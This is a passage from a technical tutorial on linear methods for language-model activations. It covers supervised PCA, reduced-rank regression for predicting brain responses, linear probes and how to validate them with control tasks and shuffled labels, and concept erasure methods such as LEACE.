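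Using the same directions for reading and writing changes the trade-off a lot. In the two-coordinate example with normalised errors, the best direction at α = 0.5 is (1, 0.28), which captures 83% of the variance but has an R² of only 0.15. When α falls below about 0.37, the best direction jumps from about (1, 0.5) to about (1, 5), the variance captured drops from 78% to 22%, and R² rises from 0.19 to 0.52. Near the jump, both directions are local optima, so a search that starts from PCA can stop at the worse one. Jorgensen and colleagues write their loss with the same matrix for reading and writing, but the eigenvector solution they use is for the version with a free decoder.

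Ritchie and colleagues report that their method has lower prediction error and explains more variance than earlier supervised versions of PCA. They suggest that the reconstruction term also limits overfitting, because it pulls the solution towards PCA.

Papazoglou and Yin (2025), in *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, found this method sensitive to the choice of λ. Their own method takes the leading eigenvectors of

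XᵀYYᵀX + κXᵀX,

where a larger κ gives more weight to variance. For one label, this is proportional to the matrix C + θccᵀ from the analysis of sprinkling, with θ = n/κ. In the two-coordinate example, the R² of the first direction therefore cannot exceed 0.29, the figure for the mean difference, however strongly the labels count. Their version for class labels is equivalent to using 0/1 label columns when X is centred.

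They compared the methods on 1,058 songs with 116 audio features, predicting two labels that describe where each song came from. The table gives averages over 20 random splits:

| method | variance, 2 directions | squared error, 2 directions | variance, 10 directions | squared error, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 49.0% | 0.975 | 76.4% | 0.870 |
| partial least squares | 36.1% | 0.898 | 56.6% | 0.806 |
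| multiobjective supervised PCA | 47.3% | 0.963 | 73.0% | 0.812 |
| covariance-supervised PCA | 46.4% | 0.888 | 75.6% | 0.837 |

With two directions, covariance-supervised PCA came within 3 points of the variance PCA captured and had the lowest error. Papazoglou and Yin also claim the lowest error for it with 10 directions, but partial least squares and the multiobjective method have lower errors in their own figures. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Eight principal components captured 73.0% of the variance. By the bound, replacing the last two of 10 with label directions could reduce the variance captured by at most 3.4 points, and the actual reduction was 0.8.

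The advantage over PCA can be much larger when the data have few inputs and many coordinates. On gene measurements from leukaemia patients, two directions from covariance-supervised PCA captured 26% of the variance and gave the correct leukaemia type in 85% of test cases, compared with 27% and 62% for two principal components. The test set had only 34 patients, and none of these comparisons included principal covariates regression.

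An older approach by Bair and colleagues discards every coordinate whose correlation with the label is below a threshold, then applies PCA to the rest. Costantini, Lang and Sijtsma (2023), in *Supervised dimensionality reduction for multiple imputation by chained equations*, call this "discrete supervision". In the two-coordinate example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only x₂, which classifies 84% of points correctly. The approach suits gene data better than activations, because rotating the residual stream changes which coordinates pass the threshold. It can also discard a coordinate that is useful only in combination with others, like the heartbeat sensor in Haufe's example.

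### Choosing the rank and α

In most of these methods, the researcher chooses k separately. *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty* (Liu, Verbeij and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses it through a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The method predicts the weighted labels and activations together from X, subtracts a constant from each singular value of the predictions, and drops any that would become negative. A larger constant leaves fewer directions and shrinks those that remain.

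In simulations with four true directions, the method predicted better than ridge regression (regression with a penalty on squared weights) when there were several labels and more coordinates than inputs. Otherwise the two predicted similarly well. The method's own penalty tended to keep too many directions. When Liu and colleagues added six strong directions unrelated to the labels, it generally kept between four and 10 directions.

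They also predicted depression scores for 240 adults from 36 questionnaire items on coping. The new method and ridge regression had the same average error, but the new method used about four directions. They also predicted age and six psychological measures from 4,950 measures of brain connectivity. On 385 people outside the training set, the new method's R² for age was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for ridge regression with one penalty for all seven labels. Ridge regression with a separate penalty for each label reached 0.22.

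Labels had little influence in either application, because Liu and colleagues estimated α by maximum likelihood and obtained 0.97 and 0.997. The likelihood rule that Ritchie and colleagues derive explains why. For standardised columns, it amounts to

α / (1 − α) = (d / q) × (label noise / activation noise),

where each noise term is the average error variance per column. With equal noise, 36 items and one label give α = 36/37, or 0.97. For 4,096 activation coordinates and one label, α would be 0.9998. Maximum likelihood treats every coordinate as another measurement to explain, so it is a poor way to choose α when the researcher mainly cares about a single label. Validation error is a better guide for prediction, perhaps with a minimum requirement for variance captured.

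### Predicting brain responses from language-model activations

With hundreds of labels, reduced-rank regression can show how many directions are needed to predict them all. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) applies it to brain recordings of people listening to speech. Each row of X holds a language model's activations for one word, and the columns of Y hold brain responses.

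The recordings came from nine people with electrodes in or on the brain who heard a 30-minute podcast, three with implanted electrodes who watched the film *Cars 2*, and eight who heard stories in an fMRI scanner. Paris and Finn used five trained language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and a GPT-2 with random weights. They took activations from each model at five depths.

For each model and layer, they found k directions by reduced-rank regression, projected the activations onto them, fitted a new regression and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data. For comparison, they did the same with the first k principal components. They defined the required rank as the smallest k at which both weakly and strongly predictable recording sites reached 99% of their best performance.

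Reduced-rank regression needed tens of directions, or 1 to 3% of the original dimensions, with an average of 20 on the podcast data, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Reduced-rank regression also often predicted held-out responses better than a regression on all the activations, which suggests that the discarded directions mostly added noise. PCA did not improve predictions in this way.

Reduced-rank regression has an advantage by design because it chooses directions to predict these responses. As a stronger test, Paris and Finn fitted the subspace on all participants but one, then fitted only the final regression on the remaining person, whose data had not helped choose the directions. Tens of directions were still enough. On the podcast and fMRI data, the required rank was similar to that of a subspace fitted with the person's own data, but the difference was larger on the film data.

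Transfer between data sets was weaker. In all six combinations, a subspace from one data set recovered predictive performance with fewer directions than transferred principal components, but it needed more than a subspace fitted on the target data. Part of this loss probably comes from differences between the texts, because principal components also transferred poorly and they do not depend on brain data. The two losses had a correlation of 0.58 across 184 cases, but many of those cases share a model or a data set, so they are not independent.

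The exact rank depends on the definition and the recordings. When Paris and Finn included sites with almost no predictable response, the required rank rose by about 1,000 for some layers. They note that coarse or noisy recordings may contain too little information to reveal more than a few dozen directions. A low rank could therefore reflect the limits of the measurements rather than a simple relationship between brains and language models.

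It is also unclear which properties of the text make the directions predictive. Speech loudness was easier to decode from the reduced-rank subspace than from an equally large PCA subspace. The models received only a transcript, so the subspace must contain properties of the text that vary with loudness. Even with random weights, GPT-2's embedding layer predicted responses better than chance at 350 podcast electrodes, compared with 275 for the trained embedding layer, but the trained model did much better in later layers.

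Paris and Finn did not test how changing activations affects a model's output. Their results therefore show which directions predict brain responses, but not which directions the language models use to process text.

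## Linear probes, and how to check a fit

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations. It is trained only for prediction, while principal covariates regression balances prediction against reconstruction. Probes are simple to fit, but when activations have thousands of coordinates, probes can also fit labels unrelated to the activations.

### Training a probe

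For two classes, the usual choice is logistic regression. A weight vector w and an intercept b turn each activation x into a probability of belonging to class +1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵀx − b)).

Training adjusts w and b in small steps to minimise

−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ + (γ/2)‖w‖²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the true class of input i. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. The second term is a penalty on long weight vectors, and the researcher chooses its strength γ. Without a penalty, training never settles if some w separates the classes perfectly, because doubling that w makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss again.

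In the two-coordinate example, with unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression gives b = 0 and w = (0.22, 2), which points in the same direction, (1, 9), as discriminant analysis. The two methods agree because, for Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix, the log-odds are exactly 2μᵀC_within⁻¹x. Logistic regression does not assume Gaussian classes, so the directions can differ on real activations.

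A strong penalty rotates the probe toward the difference between the class means. When the classes are equally common, the loss at w = 0 falls fastest in that direction, so a heavily penalised probe in the example points along (1, 1). The mean-difference classifier uses the same direction without any training and puts its threshold halfway between the class means.

For numerical labels, ridge regression has the solution w = (C + γI)⁻¹c. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) used it in *AdaptiveK* to predict the complexity of a text, which another language model had scored from 0 to 10. They tried seven penalties from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 100, which had the lowest error in five-fold cross-validation. The equivalent γ depends on whether the software sums or averages the squared errors. If it sums them over 250,000 texts, a penalty of 100 corresponds to γ = 0.0004. On test data for the small model Pythia-70M,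 the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.72 for the linear probe and 0.74 for a small neural network, so a nonlinear readout gained little.

### What a probe leaves out

A probe for q classes has one weight vector per class. Adding the same vector to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only q − 1 directions matter, and a true/false probe has one. The loss doesn't measure how well these directions describe the activations. The weights also don't show how much label information lies outside these directions, so measuring that requires a leakage test.

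The weights w of a penalised probe are a weighted sum of the training activations, because at the minimum the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient from the inputs that the probe has not yet classified with full confidence. Leask and Al Moubayed rebuilt probe directions from as few as 10 activations while maintaining performance. They also warn that probes, despite their simplicity, can exploit spurious correlations.

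### Probes with a bottleneck

A researcher can make all the classes share k directions by writing the weights as a product AB, as in reduced-rank regression. The d × k matrix A computes the scores, and the k × q matrix B turns them into one number per class. The researcher trains both matrices together by gradient descent on the logistic loss, because there is no closed-form solution. Only the space spanned by the columns of A is meaningful, because B can undo any invertible mixing of the scores.

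In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such probes on ELMo, an early language model, to recognise 45 parts of speech. Accuracy was 97.2% without a bottleneck and 97.0% with k = 10. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, also from 2019, learns a linear map after which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. Limiting the rank of that map works in the same way.

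Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a separate probe at every rank from 1 to 32 and at larger ranks in doubling steps. They kept the smallest rank whose accuracy came within five percentage points of the best. In ELMo and BERT, predicting a word's part of speech took 4 to 10 directions, predicting the grammatical relation between two words took 3 to 6, and finding the word that another word depends on took 11 to 21.

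These ranks depend on the tolerance and on the classifier. Hernandez and Andreas used the scores as input to a neural network with one hidden layer. Linear probes did slightly worse, so a linear readout misses some of the information in the subspaces. When they selected coordinates instead of directions, they needed far more of them, over half of all coordinates, to stay within five points. In many layers, they also found that the subspace for parts of speech contained a smaller one for the different kinds of verb, with about half the rank.

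### PCA before the probe

A probe also becomes low-rank if the researcher trains it on the first k principal component scores. If w_z holds the k trained weights, the same probe in the full space has weights

w = Vₖw_z,

and it gives every activation the same score as before. If the researcher standardised the coordinates first, each entry of w also needs dividing by that coordinate's standard deviation. Every direction outside the chosen components gets a weight of zero by construction.

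Ridge regression also shrinks the probe's weights along low-variance directions, but more gradually. It multiplies the ordinary regression weight along principal direction i by λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), which is close to one for directions with large variance and close to zero for those with little. PCA uses a factor of one for the first k directions and zero for the rest. In the two-coordinate example, setting k = 1 restricts the probe to the direction (1, 0.12) and reduces accuracy from 85% to 65%.

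Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, used 64 components to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in posts from Twitter and Reddit. They read the last token in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For the mean-difference classifier, using the full space instead changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point. (AUROC is the probability that a random rhetorical question scores above a random genuine one, so chance is 0.5.)

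That check does not extend to their trained probes. For two equally common classes, the squared distance between the means along a principal direction can't exceed 4λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along that direction, so dropping low-variance directions hardly changes the mean difference. A trained probe, however, can put large weights on those directions. They can also separate two classes despite their small share of the variance, which weakens Yao and colleagues' argument that later components add little because each explains well under 1% of the variance.

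Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how small models respond to questions they can't answer. Some refuse, and others make up an answer. Kazei used 784 questions and mainly tested Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. Five-fold cross-validation left about 627 questions for training, so Kazei standardised the activations and kept 16 components, which gave about 39 questions per weight. Varying the number of components from 4 to 64 changed the peak accuracy by at most five percentage points for each label. Five points is small compared with a lead of 16 points over always guessing the most common class, but it is larger than a lead of two or three points over a classifier that sees only the question.

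### Probes that score alike but point in different directions

Yao and colleagues compared the mean difference with two trained probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The trained probes were almost identical, with a cosine close to 1. Their cosine with the mean difference was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data, even though all three had similar AUROC on Reddit. The mean difference also ranked the questions differently from the trained probes. Its highest-scoring fifth of questions shared only about 40% of its members with a trained probe's highest-scoring fifth, while the lowest-scoring fifths shared about two thirds.

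Some disagreement is expected, because a mean difference is a pattern and a trained probe is a set of readout weights. In the two-coordinate example, the scores from (1, 1) and (1, 9) correlate at only 0.74.

The comparison between data sets is more informative. Probes trained on one data set reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but their cosine similarity with probes trained on that other set was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The highest-scoring fifths often shared less than a third of their members, compared with the fifth expected from unrelated rankings. The mean differences, which are patterns rather than weights, also differed between data sets.

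Yao and colleagues then ranked the Reddit paragraphs by each of the two mean differences. The paragraphs ranked highest by the Reddit direction tended to be long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduce each step, and the top 1% averaged 189 tokens. Those ranked highest by the Twitter direction tended to be short, conversational questions, and the top 1% averaged 126 tokens. They conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions. Each direction may instead mix the label with features that accompany it in its data set, such as length. Each direction also lies in the 64-component subspace of its own data set, which limits how high the cosine between them can be.

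A change of coordinates can have a similar effect. Kazei trained two probes for refusals on the last layer's activations, one before the final normalisation and one after it. Their accuracies were 88.9% and 89.4%, but the cosine between their directions was 0.49. Part of this difference is only a change of units. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, so the same readout has different weights before and after it.

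### Why a perfect training fit means little

Take 500 activations with 4,096 coordinates in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Give each a label of +1 or −1 in any way at all. A probe that fits these labels exactly has to satisfy

wᵀxᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every input. That makes 500 equations with 4,097 unknowns, and general position ensures that the equations don't contradict one another. A solution therefore exists for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible labellings. Its scores match the labels perfectly, so the training accuracy is 100% and the training canonical correlation is 1, even if the labels came from coin flips.

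The problem can persist even when there are more inputs than coordinates. Cover showed in 1965 that half of all two-class labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position in d dimensions are linearly separable. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore perfectly fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 such inputs.

Even the mean-difference classifier, which makes no attempt to fit individual inputs, overfits badly. Suppose that the 500 inputs are split equally between two Gaussian classes with a variance of one in every direction, and that the true class means are 2 apart. The best direction then classifies 84% of inputs correctly. Random error in the two averages adds a vector of length √(4 × 4096/500) ≈ 5.7 to the true difference, almost three times as long as the difference itself. The results are approximately:

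| labels | training accuracy | held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| real | 99.9% | 63% |
| random | 99.8% | 50% |

The training accuracies are almost the same, so they can't be used to tell a real label from a random one. The fitted direction is also unreliable. Its cosine with the true difference is about 0.33, and two directions fitted to separate samples of 500 from the same classes have a cosine of only about 0.11, although they score equally well. Any comparison of probe directions needs this second cosine as a baseline, which a researcher can estimate by fitting the same probe to two random halves of one data set. Real activations have their variance concentrated in fewer directions, which usually makes the problem milder.

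### Splitting the data

The following procedure applies to any supervised direction, whether it comes from a probe, discriminant analysis or CCA:

1. Group the inputs that share a prompt, template, document or word. Assign whole groups to four sets: fitting, training, validation and test.
2. On the fitting set, compute the centring averages, any PCA and the k directions.
3. On the training set, train a classifier or regression on the k scores.
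4. On the validation set, choose γ, k, the layer and the token position.
5. On the test set, measure label fit once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with shuffled labels, control labels and random subspaces.

A plain probe combines steps 2 and 3. With few inputs, cross-validation can replace the fixed sets, as long as every fold repeats all the fitting and selection steps.

Grouped splits show when a probe is recognising near-copies of its training inputs. Kazei's questions come from 21 files of templated questions, with up to 100 in each, but the folds were not grouped by file. An automated audit found 63 groups of near-duplicates among 400 of the questions. The accuracies are therefore probably too high. The probe's lead over classifiers that use only the question text may not be, because, as Kazei notes, duplicates should help those classifiers at least as much as the probe.

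Using separate data for the subspace and the classifier exposes any separation created by fitting the subspace. If we fitted the direction on all the labelled inputs and cross-validated only the classifier, we would measure an accuracy of about 99.8% on the 500 random labels above, because every fold contains inputs used to choose the direction. The accuracy on an untouched test set would be 50%. Training the classifier on the same inputs as the subspace and testing it on new ones gives a valid estimate of accuracy, but the classifier usually performs worse than it could, because it learns from scores that are more separated than those of new inputs.

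Selecting methods on a validation set, separate from the test set, reveals apparent gains that come from choosing among many options. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 two-class tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Their baselines included logistic regression with a penalty and regression on PCA scores, each with 10 possible settings. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC and reported its test result. Adding probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to the options slightly lowered the average test result, although these probes had the best validation AUROC on 14 tasks. If they had selected methods on the test data, adding an option could not have lowered the average.

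### Shrinkage and rank

Refitting with several values of the penalty γ shows whether a fit depends on directions whose variance is poorly estimated. If held-out accuracy rises steeply as γ increases, the original fit relied on noise. If accuracy stays level while the fitted direction rotates, the data are sufficient for prediction but don't identify a particular direction, so the researcher should not interpret the weights.

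CCA needs the same treatment, plus the correlation between held-out scores and held-out labels to help choose γ. Its training correlations can't be used for this when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, because they are all 1.

Plotting held-out label fit against k shows whether a claim about rank holds only for one choice of k. If a label needs few directions, the curve rises quickly and then levels off. If the curve keeps rising, any single k is arbitrary. When the curve is flat, choosing the k with the highest validation accuracy tends to overestimate the rank. Hernandez and Andreas's rule of taking the smallest k whose accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of the best is more stable, provided the researcher reports the tolerance.

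### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the activations but keeps the class sizes. If the complete procedure still predicts shuffled labels on the test set, information is leaking between the sets or a selection step is inflating the result. When Kazei shuffled the labels and kept the best layer, the probe still beat a text classifier by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of cases. A one-point lead in this setting could therefore come from chance and layer selection alone.

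One shuffle is not enough to show how much the result varies by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages 10 shuffles, which gives a reasonable baseline. But even if the real result beats all 10, the smallest p-value available is 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles. For regression, the study reports the error reduction

1 − (error with real labels) / (error with shuffled labels).

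This measure can make a poor probe look better than it is. A regression that overfits shuffled labels makes larger errors than predicting the average label would, so the denominator grows and the score rises. R² does not have this problem, because it always compares the probe's errors with those from predicting the average label.

Sometimes a control should shuffle only part of the labels' structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled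 labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect differences between activations at the same position.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to expose a probe that memorises words instead of reading a property. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels:

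| probe on ELMo | real labels | control labels | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost the whole vocabulary. A narrow bottleneck made it more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training to limit overfitting, did not.

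A control task differs from shuffling labels, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which could mean either. Labels drawn separately for each input don't carry over to new inputs, so held-out accuracy stays at chance. Hewitt and Liang's labels do carry over, because each word keeps its label and the same words appear in the training and test sets. If a researcher puts different words in the two sets, memorising words no longer helps, so this grouped split serves much of the same purpose as a control task.

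Hernandez and Andreas found that control labels also need more directions than real labels. For parts of speech, the real labels needed at most 10 directions and the control labels needed between 26 and 256. The two needed similar numbers when the task was to find the word on which another depends, probably because the control task had only three possible labels.

Selectivity may not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the model for the label. It was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% on the control labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. Control labels are random, but each word always gets the same label, and activations contain the word's identity. High control accuracy can therefore mean either that the probe memorises easily or that the word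 is easy to read from the activations.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both kinds of label.

### Random subspaces and text baselines

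Comparing a fitted subspace with random subspaces of the same rank shows whether almost any k directions would capture the label. To draw a random subspace, a researcher fills a d × k matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and orthonormalises its columns. If the variance within classes is the same in every direction, a random subspace keeps, on average, k/d of the squared distance between class means. Two classes whose means are 8 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions are still about 1 standard deviation apart in a random 64-dimensional subspace, which is enough to classify 69% of inputs correctly.

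With many classes, the random-subspace baseline can be far above the share of the most common class. In Naowarat and colleagues' speech data, classification from a random subspace was 57.9% accurate, while the most common speech sound made up 7.8% of the data. If a few directions hold most of the variance, a random projection largely reflects those directions, so the first k principal components are a useful second baseline.

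A classifier that sees only the input text exposes a different failure: reading from the activations what the question already gives away. Kazei trained several on the words of the question, simple features such as its length and the year it mentions, its subject area and, where appropriate, its expected difficulty. The table compares the best of them with the probe on Qwen3-1.7B:

| label | commonest class | text classifier | probe |
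|---|---|---|---|
| question about events after the training cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| model answers correctly | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| same, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| model refuses rather than answering wrongly | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |

The probe seems to predict whether the answer will be correct much better than always guessing the most common class. Its lead over the text classifier is much smaller, and for obscure facts it does worse than the text classifier. The probe's lead for correct answers is within the variation between folds, whereas its lead for refusals is about four times that variation. The result also depends on the model. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the probe for correct answers beat the best text classifier by about 25 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by 4 points in Qwen3-1.7B.

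### Shifted data

Testing on data from another source exposes a direction that relies on features of one data set. Kazei fitted probes for correct answers on each of three question sets and applied them to the other two without refitting. The table gives their average lead over always guessing the commonest class:

| model | same question set | other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points |
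| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points |

Gemma's probes would have looked better than Qwen's on familiar questions, but they transferred worst. One Gemma probe was right 38.3% of the time on PopQA, where always guessing the most common class gives 80.2%. Because Kazei kept the centring, scaling and threshold from the original questions, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the direction failed or only the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so reporting it alongside accuracy would separate the two failures.

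Validation data from the original source can't be used to predict which method will transfer to shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose one logistic regression and one sparse autoencoder probe in advance and compared them on eight shifted data sets, made by changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression transferred better than the sparse autoencoder probe.

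A probe can also fail on another version of the model even when the activations still encode the label. Leask and Al Moubayed attribute part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models to simple transformations of the activation space. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model tests whether the label is still linearly readable. If the new probe works and the old one does not, the label is still readable, but along a different direction.

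## What remains outside the subspace: leakage and erasure

When a classifier predicts a label well from activations projected onto a subspace, the subspace contains information about the label. But other parts of the activations may contain the same information, so a different subspace might work equally well. To test this, a researcher removes the subspace from the activations and trains a new classifier on what is left.

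### Redundant information

Suppose that 100 coordinates each have a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of all 100 coordinates classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly, and the sum of either the first 50 or the last 50 classifies 98% correctly. Removing the sum of the first 50 would still allow 98% accuracy, because the last 50 would be unchanged, but removing the sum of all 100 would leave any linear classifier at chance, because the class means differ only along that direction.

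Naowarat and colleagues found an extreme case in BERT models fine-tuned to predict people's professions from their biographies. A linear classifier was right 84.1% of the time using all the activations, and just as often using only a random subspace of the same size as the fitted ones. High accuracy inside a subspace of the fine-tuned models was therefore no evidence that it encoded profession better than a random subspace would. In the original BERT, a random subspace did much worse than all the activations.

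### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues therefore judge a subspace by four numbers. Two concern the label itself, and two concern some other label in the same data:

- Retention is the accuracy of a classifier trained inside the subspace to predict the label.
- Leakage is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the same label after the researcher has removed the subspace.
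- Purity is the error rate of a classifier trained inside the subspace to predict the other label. A high value means that the subspace contains little information about it.
- Interference is the error rate of a classifier trained to predict the other label after removal. A low value means that removal did little damage.

Ideally, retention equals the accuracy from the full activations, and leakage equals the share of the most common class. These limits differ between labels, so a leakage of 55% is close to ideal for a balanced two-class label but far too high for a label with 40 speakers. Low leakage also means little if the label was already hard to read from the full activations.

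Purity and interference depend on which label defines the subspace. A gender subspace has one direction, which can hardly distinguish 28 professions, so its purity is almost automatically high. A profession subspace has many more directions, so it can easily contain gender information.

### Removing a probe's direction

Concept erasure means editing activations so that no predictor of a given kind can predict the label better than a constant guess. An obvious attempt is to remove the direction of a trained probe. If w holds the probe's weights at unit length, orthogonal removal replaces an activation x with x − (wᵀx)w. The covariance between the activations and the label changes from c to

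c − (wᵀc)w,

which is zero only if w is parallel to c, the mean difference. A trained probe usually points elsewhere, so the class means stay apart and a new probe can find the remaining difference.

In the two-coordinate example, removing the best probe direction, (1, 9), leaves only the direction (9, −1). The class means are then 1.77 apart instead of 2.83, and a new classifier is right Φ(8/√730) ≈ 62% of the time. If the probe direction is almost perpendicular to the mean difference, as can happen with real activations, removing it hardly moves the class means.

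Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier, removes its directions, and repeats this on the remainder until accuracy is near chance. In the two-coordinate example, the second round removes (9, −1) and leaves nothing. Activations with many coordinates can lose more directions before they become useless, but the removed directions accumulate. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to remove 18 parts of speech from BERT this way. Twenty rounds removed 360 directions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

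In an older approach, a second network, the adversary, is trained alongside the main network to predict the label from its activations, while the main network is trained to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a new adversary, trained afterwards, can often recover the label. RLACE (2022) applies the adversarial method to activations from a network that is already trained. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, a linear predictor is trained to recover the label while a linear map of limited rank is trained to prevent this. RLACE came close to removing gender completely from BERT activations with a small edit, but it needs a gradient search. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieved complete removal with a formula and was about 100 times faster.

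### Deriving LEACE

Belrose and colleagues proved that, for any convex loss such as the logistic loss, a linear predictor can't beat a constant guess if all classes have the same mean activation. By convexity, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class's mean activation. If the class means coincide, the average predictions do too, and guessing that value every time does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, some small linear change to the constant predictor lowers the logistic loss. For class labels, the means are equal exactly when the cross-covariance C_XY is zero.

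LEACE is the linear edit that satisfies this condition with the smallest mean squared distance between the original and edited activations. For centred activations x and an edit x → Px, LEACE chooses P to minimise the mean of ‖Px − x‖² subject to PC_XY = 0.

Whitening makes the problem easy. Let z = C^(−1/2)x, so that x = C^(1/2)z, and write the edited activation as Hz. Because the coordinates of z are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the mean squared change is

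‖H − C^(1/2)‖²,

and the condition becomes HM = 0, where M = C^(−1/2)C_XY is the matrix that reduced-rank regression decomposes. Every row of H must be perpendicular to the columns of M. The nearest such row to a row of C^(1/2) is its orthogonal projection, so H = C^(1/2)(I − Q), where Q projects orthogonally onto the space spanned by the columns of M. In the original coordinates,

Px = x − C^(1/2)QC^(−1/2)x.

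With a single label column, this simplifies to

Px = x − (aᵀx / aᵀc)c, where a = C⁻¹c.

LEACE therefore reads the label with the best readout weights, a, and subtracts the result along the pattern, c, which makes the edit an oblique projection. Each coordinate of the edited activation has its own row in H and its own minimum. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is best no matter how a researcher weights squared errors in different directions.

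An oblique projection is useful because the condition PC_XY = 0 determines which directions the edit must remove, but not which subspace it projects onto. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which x₁ and the label are independent, each equal to +1 or −1, and x₂ is their sum. Only x₂ covaries with the label. Setting x₂ to zero erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing x₂ with x₁ also erases it, but with a change of 1, because this keeps the part of x₂ that is independent of the label.

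SPLINCE instead uses this freedom to remove the covariance with one label while preserving the covariance with another, which a researcher may want to predict afterwards (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). It generally changes the activations more than LEACE, which makes the smallest possible change.

To fit LEACE and test it:

1. On the fitting set, compute the average activation, C and C_XY. The matrices are sums over inputs, so there is no need to hold all activations in memory.
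2. Compute C^(−1/2), leaving out directions with no variance. Multiply it by C_XY to get M, and find an orthonormal basis for the columns of M. With q classes, the basis has at most q − 1 vectors.
3. For each activation, subtract the average, whiten, project onto the basis and undo the whitening. Subtract the result from the original activation.
4. Train a new classifier on edited activations from a separate training set, and measure leakage on a test set.
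5. Remove random subspaces of the same rank for comparison.

### Erasure in the two-coordinate example

Here c = (1, 1) and a points along (1, 9). LEACE computes the score (x₁ + 9x₂)/10 and subtracts the score times (1, 1) from the activation. The score has a variance of 190/100 = 1.9 and (1, 1) has a squared length of 2, so the mean squared change is 3.8.

| edit | mean squared change | accuracy of a new classifier |
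|---|---|---|
| remove the first principal component | 10.1 | 79% |
| remove the probe direction (1, 9) | 2.3 | 62% |
| remove the mean difference (1, 1) | 7.0 | 50% |
| iterative nullspace projection, two rounds | 12.0 | 50% |
| LEACE | 3.8 | 50% |

Removing (1, 1) orthogonally and applying LEACE both preserve only x₁ − x₂, which has the same mean in both classes. Orthogonal removal turns the activation into (x₁ − x₂) × (0.5, −0.5), and LEACE into (x₁ − x₂) × (0.9, −0.1). Most of the variation in x₁ − x₂ comes from x₁, so LEACE stays closer to the original activation by putting most of that difference in the first coordinate.

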